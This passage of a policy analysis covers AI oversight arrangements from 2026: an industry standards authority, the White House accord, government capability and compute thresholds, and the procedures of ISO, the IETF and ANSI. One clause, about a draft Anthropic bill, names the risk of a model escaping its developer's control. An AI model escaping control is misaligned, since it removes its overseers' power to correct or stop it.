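Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed little about what they did with Hassabis's idea for a standards body. On 12 September, Hassabis endorsed a call by Amodei for slower AI development and linked it to "our proposal for an industry-wide standards body", according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body that grew out of Hassabis's idea, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

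The more specific claims come from unnamed people. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to start the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's tentative name and notes that The Next Web, its publisher, had not verified the report. A longer summary in Chinese, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), adds details about the body's staff and tasks.

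The reports agree that the companies first wanted a body with federal involvement. In Stan's account, a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. If these accounts are right, the plan lost its public supervisor because of politics in Washington, but the companies chose to go ahead without one. The plan therefore no longer had the feature that best justified comparing it with FINRA.

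| | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | Answers to the US government | None |
| Leadership | Board with an independent majority | Candidates under discussion |
| Testing | Writes tests and runs them with federal agencies | Supports outside testers; its own testing undecided |
| Other tasks | Encourages good practice, such as publishing technical details | Rules for reporting incidents, meaning of companies' past promises, approval of auditors |
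| Models covered | Any that reach the benchmark scores | Benchmarks still to come; Meta and many open-source developers probably outside the first round |
| Power to compel | Access to the US market, after a voluntary period | Not set out |

The working group considered people from both political parties to lead the body, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the US government's AI testing centre, was a possible scientific adviser. ETV Bharat says the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 says they had not yet formally contacted some candidates. Leaders with ties to both parties could make the body easier for Americans to accept, but they would not make it accountable if the three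 founding companies could choose and replace them.

As of 4 December 2026, the authority does not appear to have launched. Until it publishes a charter, nobody outside the working group can know whether the founders would keep control of appointments or whether the body could act against one of them.

### The White House accord

A separate arrangement already has signatures. At the end of September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments:

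- Each company will use internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team will check that the controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

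The accord names areas of danger but sets no threshold of capability or risk at which a company must stop. Instead, the companies will meet to develop standards and best practices, and each remains in charge of its own controls. This may explain why Meta could sign. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety and argued that each company should take responsibility for its own products.

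On 3 December officials and company representatives agreed on dates, according to a White House statement cited by CNA. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance by the same date.

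Each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two auditors could therefore test similar models differently and reach conclusions that can't be compared. A company might also prefer an auditor it expects to be lenient. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen millions while the firm approved its accounts, until both collapsed. They propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to hire reviewers. The Standards Authority could help by approving auditors, but its founders would be among the companies audited.

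If an auditor finds a failure, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company corrects it, but the accord sets no penalty if the company does not. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcement, and that the phrase "morally binding" was Trump's own. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who use AI for harm, which would not address a company that missed its deadline or ignored its auditor. Such a company might still face bad publicity or pressure from the White House.

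### Arguments over industry bodies

Supporters say industry bodies can act faster than legislatures. The accord's signatories gave themselves about three months to hire auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a bill members of Congress published in draft in December 2026, would take effect only after 18 months. But the bill would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Industry can also be slow. Hassabis hoped to have his review body working before the end of 2026, but its private successor still had no public charter in early December.

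Governments can also act fast under existing law, though not always well. In June 2026 a US export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. According to Axios, the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". The episode is a good reason to have a standing procedure, but a public agency could run one just as well as a private body.

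Expertise is a second advantage. According to 李, some members of the working group doubt that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing office, has the resources to examine increasingly complex models. Those members have an interest in that conclusion, but public agencies do struggle to match companies' salaries and computing power. A legislature could address the shortage of public money without private control by taxing the companies and using the money to hire testers who answer to the government.

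The companies' control over access is harder to replace. They hold the unreleased models and the records of how those models behaved in training, and they can open both to reviewers without waiting for a law. However, a company that dislikes a reviewer's findings may restrict or withdraw voluntary access.

The main objection to industry bodies is that companies would set their own test. Under Hassabis's plan, the laboratories would help develop the first evaluations they had to pass. Smaller competitors also worry that the leading companies would use this power to limit competition. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the dominant US laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and The Straits Times quotes him as asking "whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere would benefit if the leading laboratories were weaker, but it is not alone in this concern. Fladgate's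 *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions from competition law, which limits cooperation between rivals.

A review body created by AI companies could set a threshold that is too lenient for its founders and too strict for other developers. For example, it could require every frontier developer to keep a large security team and pay for months of testing. The biggest companies may already do both, so the rule would change little for them, but a small open-source developer might have to stop building frontier models. Critics should therefore ask what a proposed rule would require the founding companies to do differently.

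Industry bodies may also take the place of legislation. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. If voluntary audits made the danger look under control, legislators might feel less pressure to act. There was no sign of this in the first months. Hashim and colleagues report that by early December, Congress had three bills that would have set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and given the government power to block dangerous models. None had become law, so the accord could still weaken support for them.

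The companies' position is mixed. Amodei has called for binding regulation, OpenAI's head of global affairs has asked for a US regulatory body, and according to the accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws". These statements make it harder to claim that all the companies use self-regulation only to avoid law, although a company that sincerely supports a future law can still benefit until one is passed.

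People outside the companies disagree about the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path towards a self-regulatory standard but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard centre on the internet and society, told US public radio that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

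### Four requirements for a credible answer

Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to state publicly who inside the organisation can say no to a project, and who outside can check the decision. They expect many replies to express support and change nothing, so they require four things of any answer:

- a named person who owns the decision, because a committee or job title cannot explain afterwards why it went ahead;
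- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so;
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that neither has happened.

An answer must meet all four requirements to count. The last reflects a lesson from banking, that a power nobody has tried may fail when people need it. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them over several years, but it never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

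The White House accord clearly meets one of the requirements, because it now has dates. It names no person who owns a decision to train or release a model and instead gives oversight to a board committee, which the first requirement rules out. It requires no published figures, such as the number of problems that auditors found or companies fixed. It also gives nobody a stated power to halt training or a release. The auditor assesses the controls, and the committee oversees repairs. The accord therefore fails this test, although a company could supply the missing parts itself.

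The test's four requirements make it easier to see who holds power, but they do not make that person independent. A developer could meet all four by naming its own chief executive and admitting that no one had ever tested the stop. Anthropic's delay of its next model comes closer to passing than the accord does, because it has dates, a chief executive who took public responsibility and a halt that took place, but the company made that decision alone.

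For that reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose a supervisor inside each laboratory whom the company cannot dismiss or pay directly. The supervisor could stop training runs above a stated compute threshold, the release of models above a stated capability level, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. A company could grant this power by contract, so the six signatories of the accord could include it in the agreements they are due to sign with outside auditors by 31 December.

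## Thresholds set by governments and how they are changed

The White House accord did not specify a threshold, but the US government had already created one in June 2026. The European Union and California have written theirs into law, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would add a national one. Technical progress will make all four out of date, and very different people have the power to revise them.

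| | Threshold | Who can change it | Direction | How a developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber benchmark | Federal officials, without public notice | Up or down | No set procedure |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Up or down | Rebuttal, reassessment, EU courts |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | State legislature and governor | Up or down | Comments to the state, defence in court |
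| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | 10^26 FLOP | A Commerce Department official | Up only | Public comment, then the courts |

### A classified threshold for cyber capabilities

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the agency that protects civilian government networks lead this work and consult White House advisers and the Commerce Department. The director of the NSA then decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

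A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give agencies access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids or hospitals. The government helps choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise any licence or permit requirement for new models.

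The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that under a voluntary scheme, a major developer may refuse to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, or the review may be too short to find the danger. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, generally welcome the order but report further concerns from colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could be very good at helping someone make a pathogen and still fall below the threshold. The government runs the whole benchmark, with no evident role for outside evaluators. A company may also keep its most capable model for its own staff, in which case there is no release date from which to count back the 30 days.

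The NSA has the relevant expertise, but it also has a stake in the outcome. It spies on foreign computer networks as well as defending American ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, three days after the order the president issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. By designating a model, the NSA's director could therefore gain early access to a tool the agency wants. The director's decisions will not necessarily be biased, but people outside the government cannot check them.

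Officials can raise or lower a classified threshold without telling the public. A later president could abolish it, as Trump did in January 2025 when he revoked the 2023 order that contained the first compute threshold. A developer that disagrees with a designation cannot appeal, because the current order describes no appeal process and creates no rights enforceable in court. Formally, the developer does not need an appeal, because it can decline to hand over the model.

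### The suspension of Anthropic's models

The government also has compulsory powers. In June 2026 it used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's most capable models, for nineteen days according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The Congressional Research Service mentions advanced cyber capabilities, the kind of danger Executive Order 14409 addresses, but the government acted under export law instead of the voluntary scheme.

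Anthropic had no public threshold for judging in advance whether its models would cross a line, and no published rule on how to get them back. Customers who had built services on the models lost access without warning. De Mooy thinks universities, health systems and banks that depend on any frontier model now face the same uncertainty. In the same period, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a restricted group for two weeks before releasing it more widely. About 100 organisations had approved access to frontier models by August, but the government had not published the criteria for choosing them. De Mooy suspects the laboratories cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them.

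A government may still need some power of this kind, because people can set thresholds only for dangers they have thought of. If a model unexpectedly turned out to be able to disable hospitals, waiting for a legislature to define that ability would be reckless. But without stated criteria, developers have to guess what to avoid, and officials can use the power against one company and spare a rival without having to explain the difference. *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House* (Whitford, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, called the existing federal approach "ad hoc, opaque and blunt".

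De Mooy argues that a company facing a restriction should receive written reasons and be able to appeal to another authority, as companies can in aviation, pharmaceuticals and export control. Export control is a weaker precedent than the other two because the main US export statute exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies. A company that loses its appeal inside the government therefore has limited options.

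### Public triggers and secret tests

The government has good reasons to keep some of its work secret. A published list of hacking tasks could show foreign states which weaknesses worry American defenders. Developers could also train their models to pass published tests, which is why Hassabis wanted the tests to be secret. But according to De Mooy, the White House said it would keep the whole framework secret.

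De Mooy accepts that review before release is reasonable and that the tests can stay classified, but argues that the threshold that triggers a review can be public. US export rules have worked this way for decades. They state the encryption key length or processor performance at which controls begin, so companies can work out their obligations, while the government's assessment methods remain classified. For AI, De Mooy wants the government to publish the categories of capability that lead to a review, the standard of evidence and the way the NSA's director reaches a decision, so that developers can predict before a training run ends whether the model will face review.

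The comparison with encryption is limited because nobody can read a model's hacking ability from its training plan the way an engineer can read the length of a key from a design. The government could announce that it will review any model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in common software without human help. Developers would then know what the government is worried about, but they could still disagree about whether a particular model fits the description, and they would find out only after training it.

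A public compute threshold would be much easier for developers to predict than a secret test, but it would miss some dangerous models. De Mooy calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". The government could use both, so that developers would expect a review above a published compute figure and a secret test would decide the result. The government would still need a way to examine a suspicious model below that figure.

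De Mooy also asks for a time limit on reviews, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons. The public would receive yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. But days after the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of models.

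The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November 2026, would make NSA review compulsory for models covered by Commerce Department rules, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, and the developer could release the model if the government failed to finish in time. This would protect companies from endless delay, but it would shift the risk of slow testing to the public, since a short-staffed agency could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline. Rosen and O'Brien's colleagues note that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies give them.

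The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic drafted and privately shared a bill under which only the Commerce Department could halt a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

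Under such a law, the government would have had to persuade a judge before suspending Anthropic's models on these grounds. The company has an obvious interest in that change, but a judge would be independent of both sides, and nobody involved in the June suspension was. The difficulty is that a judge might have to weigh technical evidence about an unfamiliar danger within hours.

### The EU's presumption and its exceptions

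The EU's threshold is public because it is written into the AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will.

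The developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of the model's particular characteristics. It might show, for instance, that an inefficient training run produced a mediocre model. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument, and the duties apply if it does not.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the 10^25 compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must consider criteria that include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The compute figure is less important than it looks because, if a small team trains a dangerous model very efficiently, the Commission can bring that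 model under the rules without changing the threshold for everyone else.

A designated developer can ask the Commission to reassess the designation after six months if it has new and objective reasons. It can also challenge the designation in the EU's courts. Neither route is quick, but both are open to any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based.

The European Commission changes the threshold itself through a delegated act, which amends part of a law without a full vote on new legislation. The AI Act requires it to do this when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission first consults experts from the member states, then sends the measure to the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and to the Council, where national ministers sit. Either can block it within three months and can extend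 that period by another three. To object, the Parliament needs a majority of all its members, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which is a large majority weighted by population.

This procedure allows the threshold to be raised or lowered while elected politicians keep some control. They can veto a proposal but not amend it. If the Parliament wanted 3 × 10^25 when the Commission proposed 10^26, it could reject the proposal but could not substitute its own number. The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

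The scientific panel advises on these decisions. The Commission selects up to 60 members for their expertise in AI. They must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, may not take instructions from anyone, and must publicly declare their interests. When the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk, it can send a reasoned alert to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

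These conflict rules are stricter than any that the AI companies have set for themselves. But they exclude the people who know the newest models best, which is a loss because so much of the evidence is inside the companies. The panel also has no power to designate a model or change the threshold. The Commission chooses the experts, receives their alerts and decides how to respond, so the panel is better protected from industry than from the Commission. Still, an alert puts the scientists' reasons on record, which would make it harder for the Commission to claim later that nobody had warned it.

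The Commission has a flexible procedure for changing the threshold but does not appear to have used it. De Mooy still gave the EU's figure as 10^25 in August 2026, two years after the Act came into force. Over that time more and more models have passed 10^25, including many that are no longer close to the most advanced.

### California's annual recommendations

California's legislature kept for itself the power to change the state's threshold. SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, counts any later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have extra duties. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update these definitions.

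Five months before the law passed, two lawyers, Arnold and Bernardo (2025), urged the state to plan for this in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They argued that any fixed number will become outdated, and may cover large models that have turned out to be harmless while missing small ones that have become dangerous. They noted that SB 1047, an earlier California bill, allowed its threshold to be updated only for inflation.

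Under the law, the department should prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. These criteria are close to the three tests that Bommasani and colleagues proposed. The department must also listen to academics, companies, open-source developers and other government bodies. A company that thinks the threshold is wrong can make its case to the department, and if the state's attorney general sues it for a violation, it can argue in court that the law does not cover its model.

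The department can only recommend changes. This has the strong advantage of leaving the decision to elected officials, but it makes the process slow. A new California law normally takes effect on 1 January of the following year. If the department recommended a change on 1 January 2027 and the legislature passed it that autumn, developers would not have to comply until 2028. The legislature could also ignore the recommendation, since a technical change to a definition is unlikely to win many votes.

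SB 53 also requires the department to follow any definition in federal law, as far as it fits the state law's purposes. How Congress designs its threshold could therefore affect California's.

### Coverage under the FRONTIER Act

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Rep. Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, in July. It also applies from 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, and adds duties for richer companies. The dollar amounts in the table are totals over the previous three years. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office sets out the duties.

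| Tier | Size of company | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish a safety framework, register and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also hire a licensed private verifier |

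*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that about five companies would be in the top tier. An earlier draft of the bill used revenue alone, so a laboratory with rich investors and no product could have trained frontier models without having any duties under it. The new bottom tier covers such a laboratory. But the two higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a company that spent $20 billion on AI and sold nothing would still have only the lightest duties, even if its models were as dangerous as any competitor's.

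Congress would set the compute threshold under this bill but leave most judgments about risk to others. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It does not set an acceptable probability for such an event. Each large developer would state its own risk thresholds in its safety framework. For the biggest companies, a private verifier would then judge whether safeguards were adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Koessler and colleagues wanted regulators to make this kind of value judgment.

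A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the official, and the bill does not require Senate approval. The official would have to publish each proposed rule and consider public comments, and a company could challenge the final rule in court under general US law.

Developers would also have a clear way to challenge a suspension. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, then for 90 days at a time on a full finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts. No other federal body could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. Compared with the June suspension of Anthropic's models, this procedure would give a company reasons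 for the order, a time limit and review by a judge.

On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a summary of a new version of the bill that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The full text was still unpublished on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a change to how officials would revise the thresholds. If Congress does not pass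 the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### A threshold that can only rise

The July text lets the Under Secretary "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not reduce them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

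The effect of this rule depends on how quickly algorithms improve. Suppose that developers need three times less computation each year to reach the same capability. The amount they need for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today is then:

compute needed after t years = 10^26 ÷ 3^t

After two years, a developer could use about a ninth of the threshold, or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, to reach the capability that made lawmakers choose 10^26. That developer would have no duties under the bill.

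Growth in computing power has the opposite effect, because developers also train with more of it. A company that uses 10^25 FLOP for a training run today would use 4 × 10^25 next year if it quadrupled the compute annually, about as fast as the largest runs grew in the decade to 2024.

| Years from now | FLOP needed for today's 10^26 capability | FLOP the growing company uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
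| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^26 |

The company reaches the capability within the first year but does not cross the threshold until well into the second, so the law would apply to it about nine months late. Another company that never trains with more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP would reach the same capability after about a year and a half, and the law would never apply to it.

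Meanwhile, more companies would pass 10^26, and many of their models would no longer be among the most advanced. An official could reasonably raise the threshold to 10^27 in the second year. The growing company would then fall below the threshold again, and the capability that takes 10^26 to reach today would by then take only about one ninetieth of the new threshold. The official could correct the first of the two errors Arnold and Bernardo describe, covering harmless models, only by making the second worse.

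These figures depend on the assumed rates. Progress in algorithms is uneven, and a method that saves computation on general tasks may save less on a particular dangerous one. Slower progress would delay the problem but not remove it. If algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient each year, reaching the same capability after two years would still take less than half the original computation.

When a threshold is set in money, the amount of computation needed to reach it can rise without anyone deciding to raise it. According to Broadband Breakfast, a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If those prices fell by 30% a year, $100 million would buy about twice as much computation after two years.

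Supporters of an upward-only rule have a fair case. A company needs to know that an official will not suddenly extend the law to its products, and legislators worry that an agency will stretch its powers to cover ordinary chatbots. A capability may also become less dangerous with time. Two years after a model first learns to find a certain kind of software flaw, defenders may have used similar models to find and fix most flaws of that kind. This last argument is much weaker for biology, where a recipe for a pathogen does not become safer because more people can obtain it.

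Congress could also lower the threshold by passing another law, but recent experience makes this hard to rely on. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte told an industry conference in September that getting AI bills through Congress was "a frustratingly slow process". Eleven bills had passed one House committee in July, but none had reached a vote of the full House. If a dangerous capability needs only a ninth as much computation after a two-year delay, Congress is a poor backup for an official who cannot act.

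The rule would also cause a problem in an emergency, because the bill's procedure for suspending a dangerous model applies only to models above the compute threshold. If an efficient model below the threshold proved dangerous, the Commerce Secretary could not use that procedure, and the government would probably fall back on export controls or another power with fewer protections for the company. If the alternative is another unexplained shutdown, developers have reason to want a threshold that can be lowered as well as raised.

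Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would bring in efficient new models, but it would also bring in any new model that used as much computation as Llama 3.1 and was no more dangerous. Because compute alone cannot distinguish between these models, Arnold and Bernardo recommend pairing the compute threshold with a capability threshold, so that a developer whose model is found harmless in testing could be exempt from the heavier duties. The EU's power to designate individual models addresses the same problem by letting regulators add highly capable models that fall below the compute threshold.

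Arnold and Bernardo also suggest ways to limit an official who can raise or lower a threshold. A law can fix review dates, require public comment and state its purpose, for example by allowing an extension only to models that are among the most advanced or that substantially increase a named risk. The FRONTIER Act already contains most of this. It requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold where it will best include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that do not. But the Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds, and so cannot always meet that requirement. Congress could fix this by replacing "increase" with "change" in the clause that grants this power, and developers would still have the public comment period and 180 days' notice.

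## Open committees and consensus voting in technical standards

Governments can leave some thresholds to technical standards, which laws often refer to. Committees of engineers, company staff, officials and consumer representatives write and revise these standards. Most standards bodies are private and cannot fine anyone, so they depend on others accepting their rules. Over more than a century, they have developed procedures meant to make a result acceptable even to those who argued against it.

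Two of the largest standards bodies are ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and the IEC, which covers electrical technology. Their members are national standards organisations, one per country. A joint subcommittee writes their AI standards. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how organisations should manage AI but does not limit what a model may do. An ISO/IEC threshold for AI would normally have to go through the same steps as any other standard.

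### From proposal to publication

A country can join a committee as a participating member, which has a duty to vote, or as an observer, which can comment and attend meetings. Each country has one vote, whatever its size. In their shared rules, ISO/IEC (2026) tell each national organisation to take account of all relevant interests in its country. International associations, such as consumer federations, can apply for liaison status, which lets them comment but not vote.

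| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on starting the work. Two-thirds must agree, and four or five must supply experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if shortened |
| Working draft | The experts write a text in a working group | No fixed length |
| Committee draft | Countries comment until the chair finds consensus | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
| Enquiry | All national members vote and comment | 12 weeks |
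| Final draft | All national members vote on a fixed text | 6 weeks |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | Up to 6 weeks |

The default periods for voting and comment add up to 38 weeks. Writing the text and answering comments take much longer, and ISO estimates that the whole process takes about three years. The central office cancels a project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months, although it can grant one extension of up to a year. A committee can save time by omitting the committee draft, and can skip the final vote if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes.

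Consensus is most important at the committee stage. ISO and the IEC define it as general agreement without sustained opposition on important points from "any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders decide whether opposition meets that description and, case by case, who counts as a concerned interest. They must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but they can go ahead if they fail, and the opponents can then appeal. The organisation that runs the committee's secretariat nominates the chair, who has no vote but a great deal of influence. For the AI subcommittee, that organisation is the American member.

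While a standard is a draft, the committee sets a "stability date" by which it must confirm, revise or withdraw the published text. The date can be at most five years away for a first edition, and each later confirmation can add up to 12 years. The committee can also start a revision earlier. Some details may differ for the AI subcommittee, because its parent committee on information technology has its own procedures, set out in ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (2023).

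### Counting the votes

An enquiry draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The same conditions apply to the final draft. Suppose that 21 participating members vote for a draft and 9 vote against it, while two countries outside the committee also vote for it:

participating members in favour = 21 ÷ 30 = 70%

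all votes against = 9 ÷ 32 = 28%

The draft has the support of 23 of the 32 countries and meets the two-thirds condition, but it fails because more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Four more favourable votes from outside the committee would bring the opposition down to exactly 25%, and the draft would pass.

ISO explains that the one-quarter condition includes votes from countries that took no part in writing the standard, so they can help block it. The two-thirds condition protects participating members from being outvoted by those countries. If participating members voted 18 to 12 in favour and 20 outside countries all voted in favour, only 24% of the votes would be against, but the draft would fail because only 60% of the participating members supported it.

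Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. If two of the nine opponents in the first example gave no technical comments, 7 of the 30 counted votes would be negative, or 23%, and the draft would pass. This rule stops a country from blocking a standard without explaining what is wrong with it. It suits AI thresholds less well, because a country could accept every measurement behind a threshold and still think the threshold exposes people to too much risk. The country could probably get its vote counted by proposing a lower number, but the committee would then be debating a value judgment as if it were an engineering question.

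When a draft fails, the committee can revise it and hold another vote lasting eight weeks, return it to the committee stage, turn it into a less authoritative document, or abandon it.

### The IETF and ANSI

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules, has no national delegations. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, point out that it also has no formal membership and that anyone can join its mailing lists and meetings. Participants speak for themselves, although employers pay many of them to take part.

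Chairs of IETF working groups look for "rough consensus" instead of counting votes. Rough consensus means the group has addressed every serious objection, though not necessarily to the objector's satisfaction. IETF guidance says five people in favour and a hundred against might still amount to rough consensus, if the hundred only repeat a point the group has already answered. A company therefore gains little by sending fifty employees to a meeting. Someone who thinks the chair got it wrong can appeal to the manager responsible for that technical area, then to the IETF's steering group, and then to a separate board.

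The IETF also prefers designs that people have already built and tested. Mueller and Yoo credit this preference for the IETF's victory over ISO on network standards in the late 1980s and early 1990s. ISO had planned its system in advance, with the support of many governments, and the result was too complicated for most users. The IETF's method is hard to apply to AI thresholds. Engineers can check in an afternoon whether two computers exchange messages correctly, but they have no similar test for whether 10^26 FLOP is a safe limit.

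The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) mainly accredits other organisations to write standards and checks that they follow fair procedures. It requires the panel that approves a standard to balance interest groups, such as producers, users and people with a general interest. As a rule, no group may hold a majority of the seats, or more than a third if the standard concerns safety. The panel must answer written objections, give its reasons and tell objectors how to appeal, first to the organisation that wrote the standard and then to ANSI.

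These rules protect against one industry packing a panel and against a majority ignoring its critics. How well they work depends largely on how the organisation defines the groups. A panel on AI thresholds could give a third of its seats to developers, a third to companies that build products on their models, and a third to academics and consultants. It would satisfy the balance rule even if most of its members depended on the AI industry for their income, and the people exposed to the risk might have no seat.

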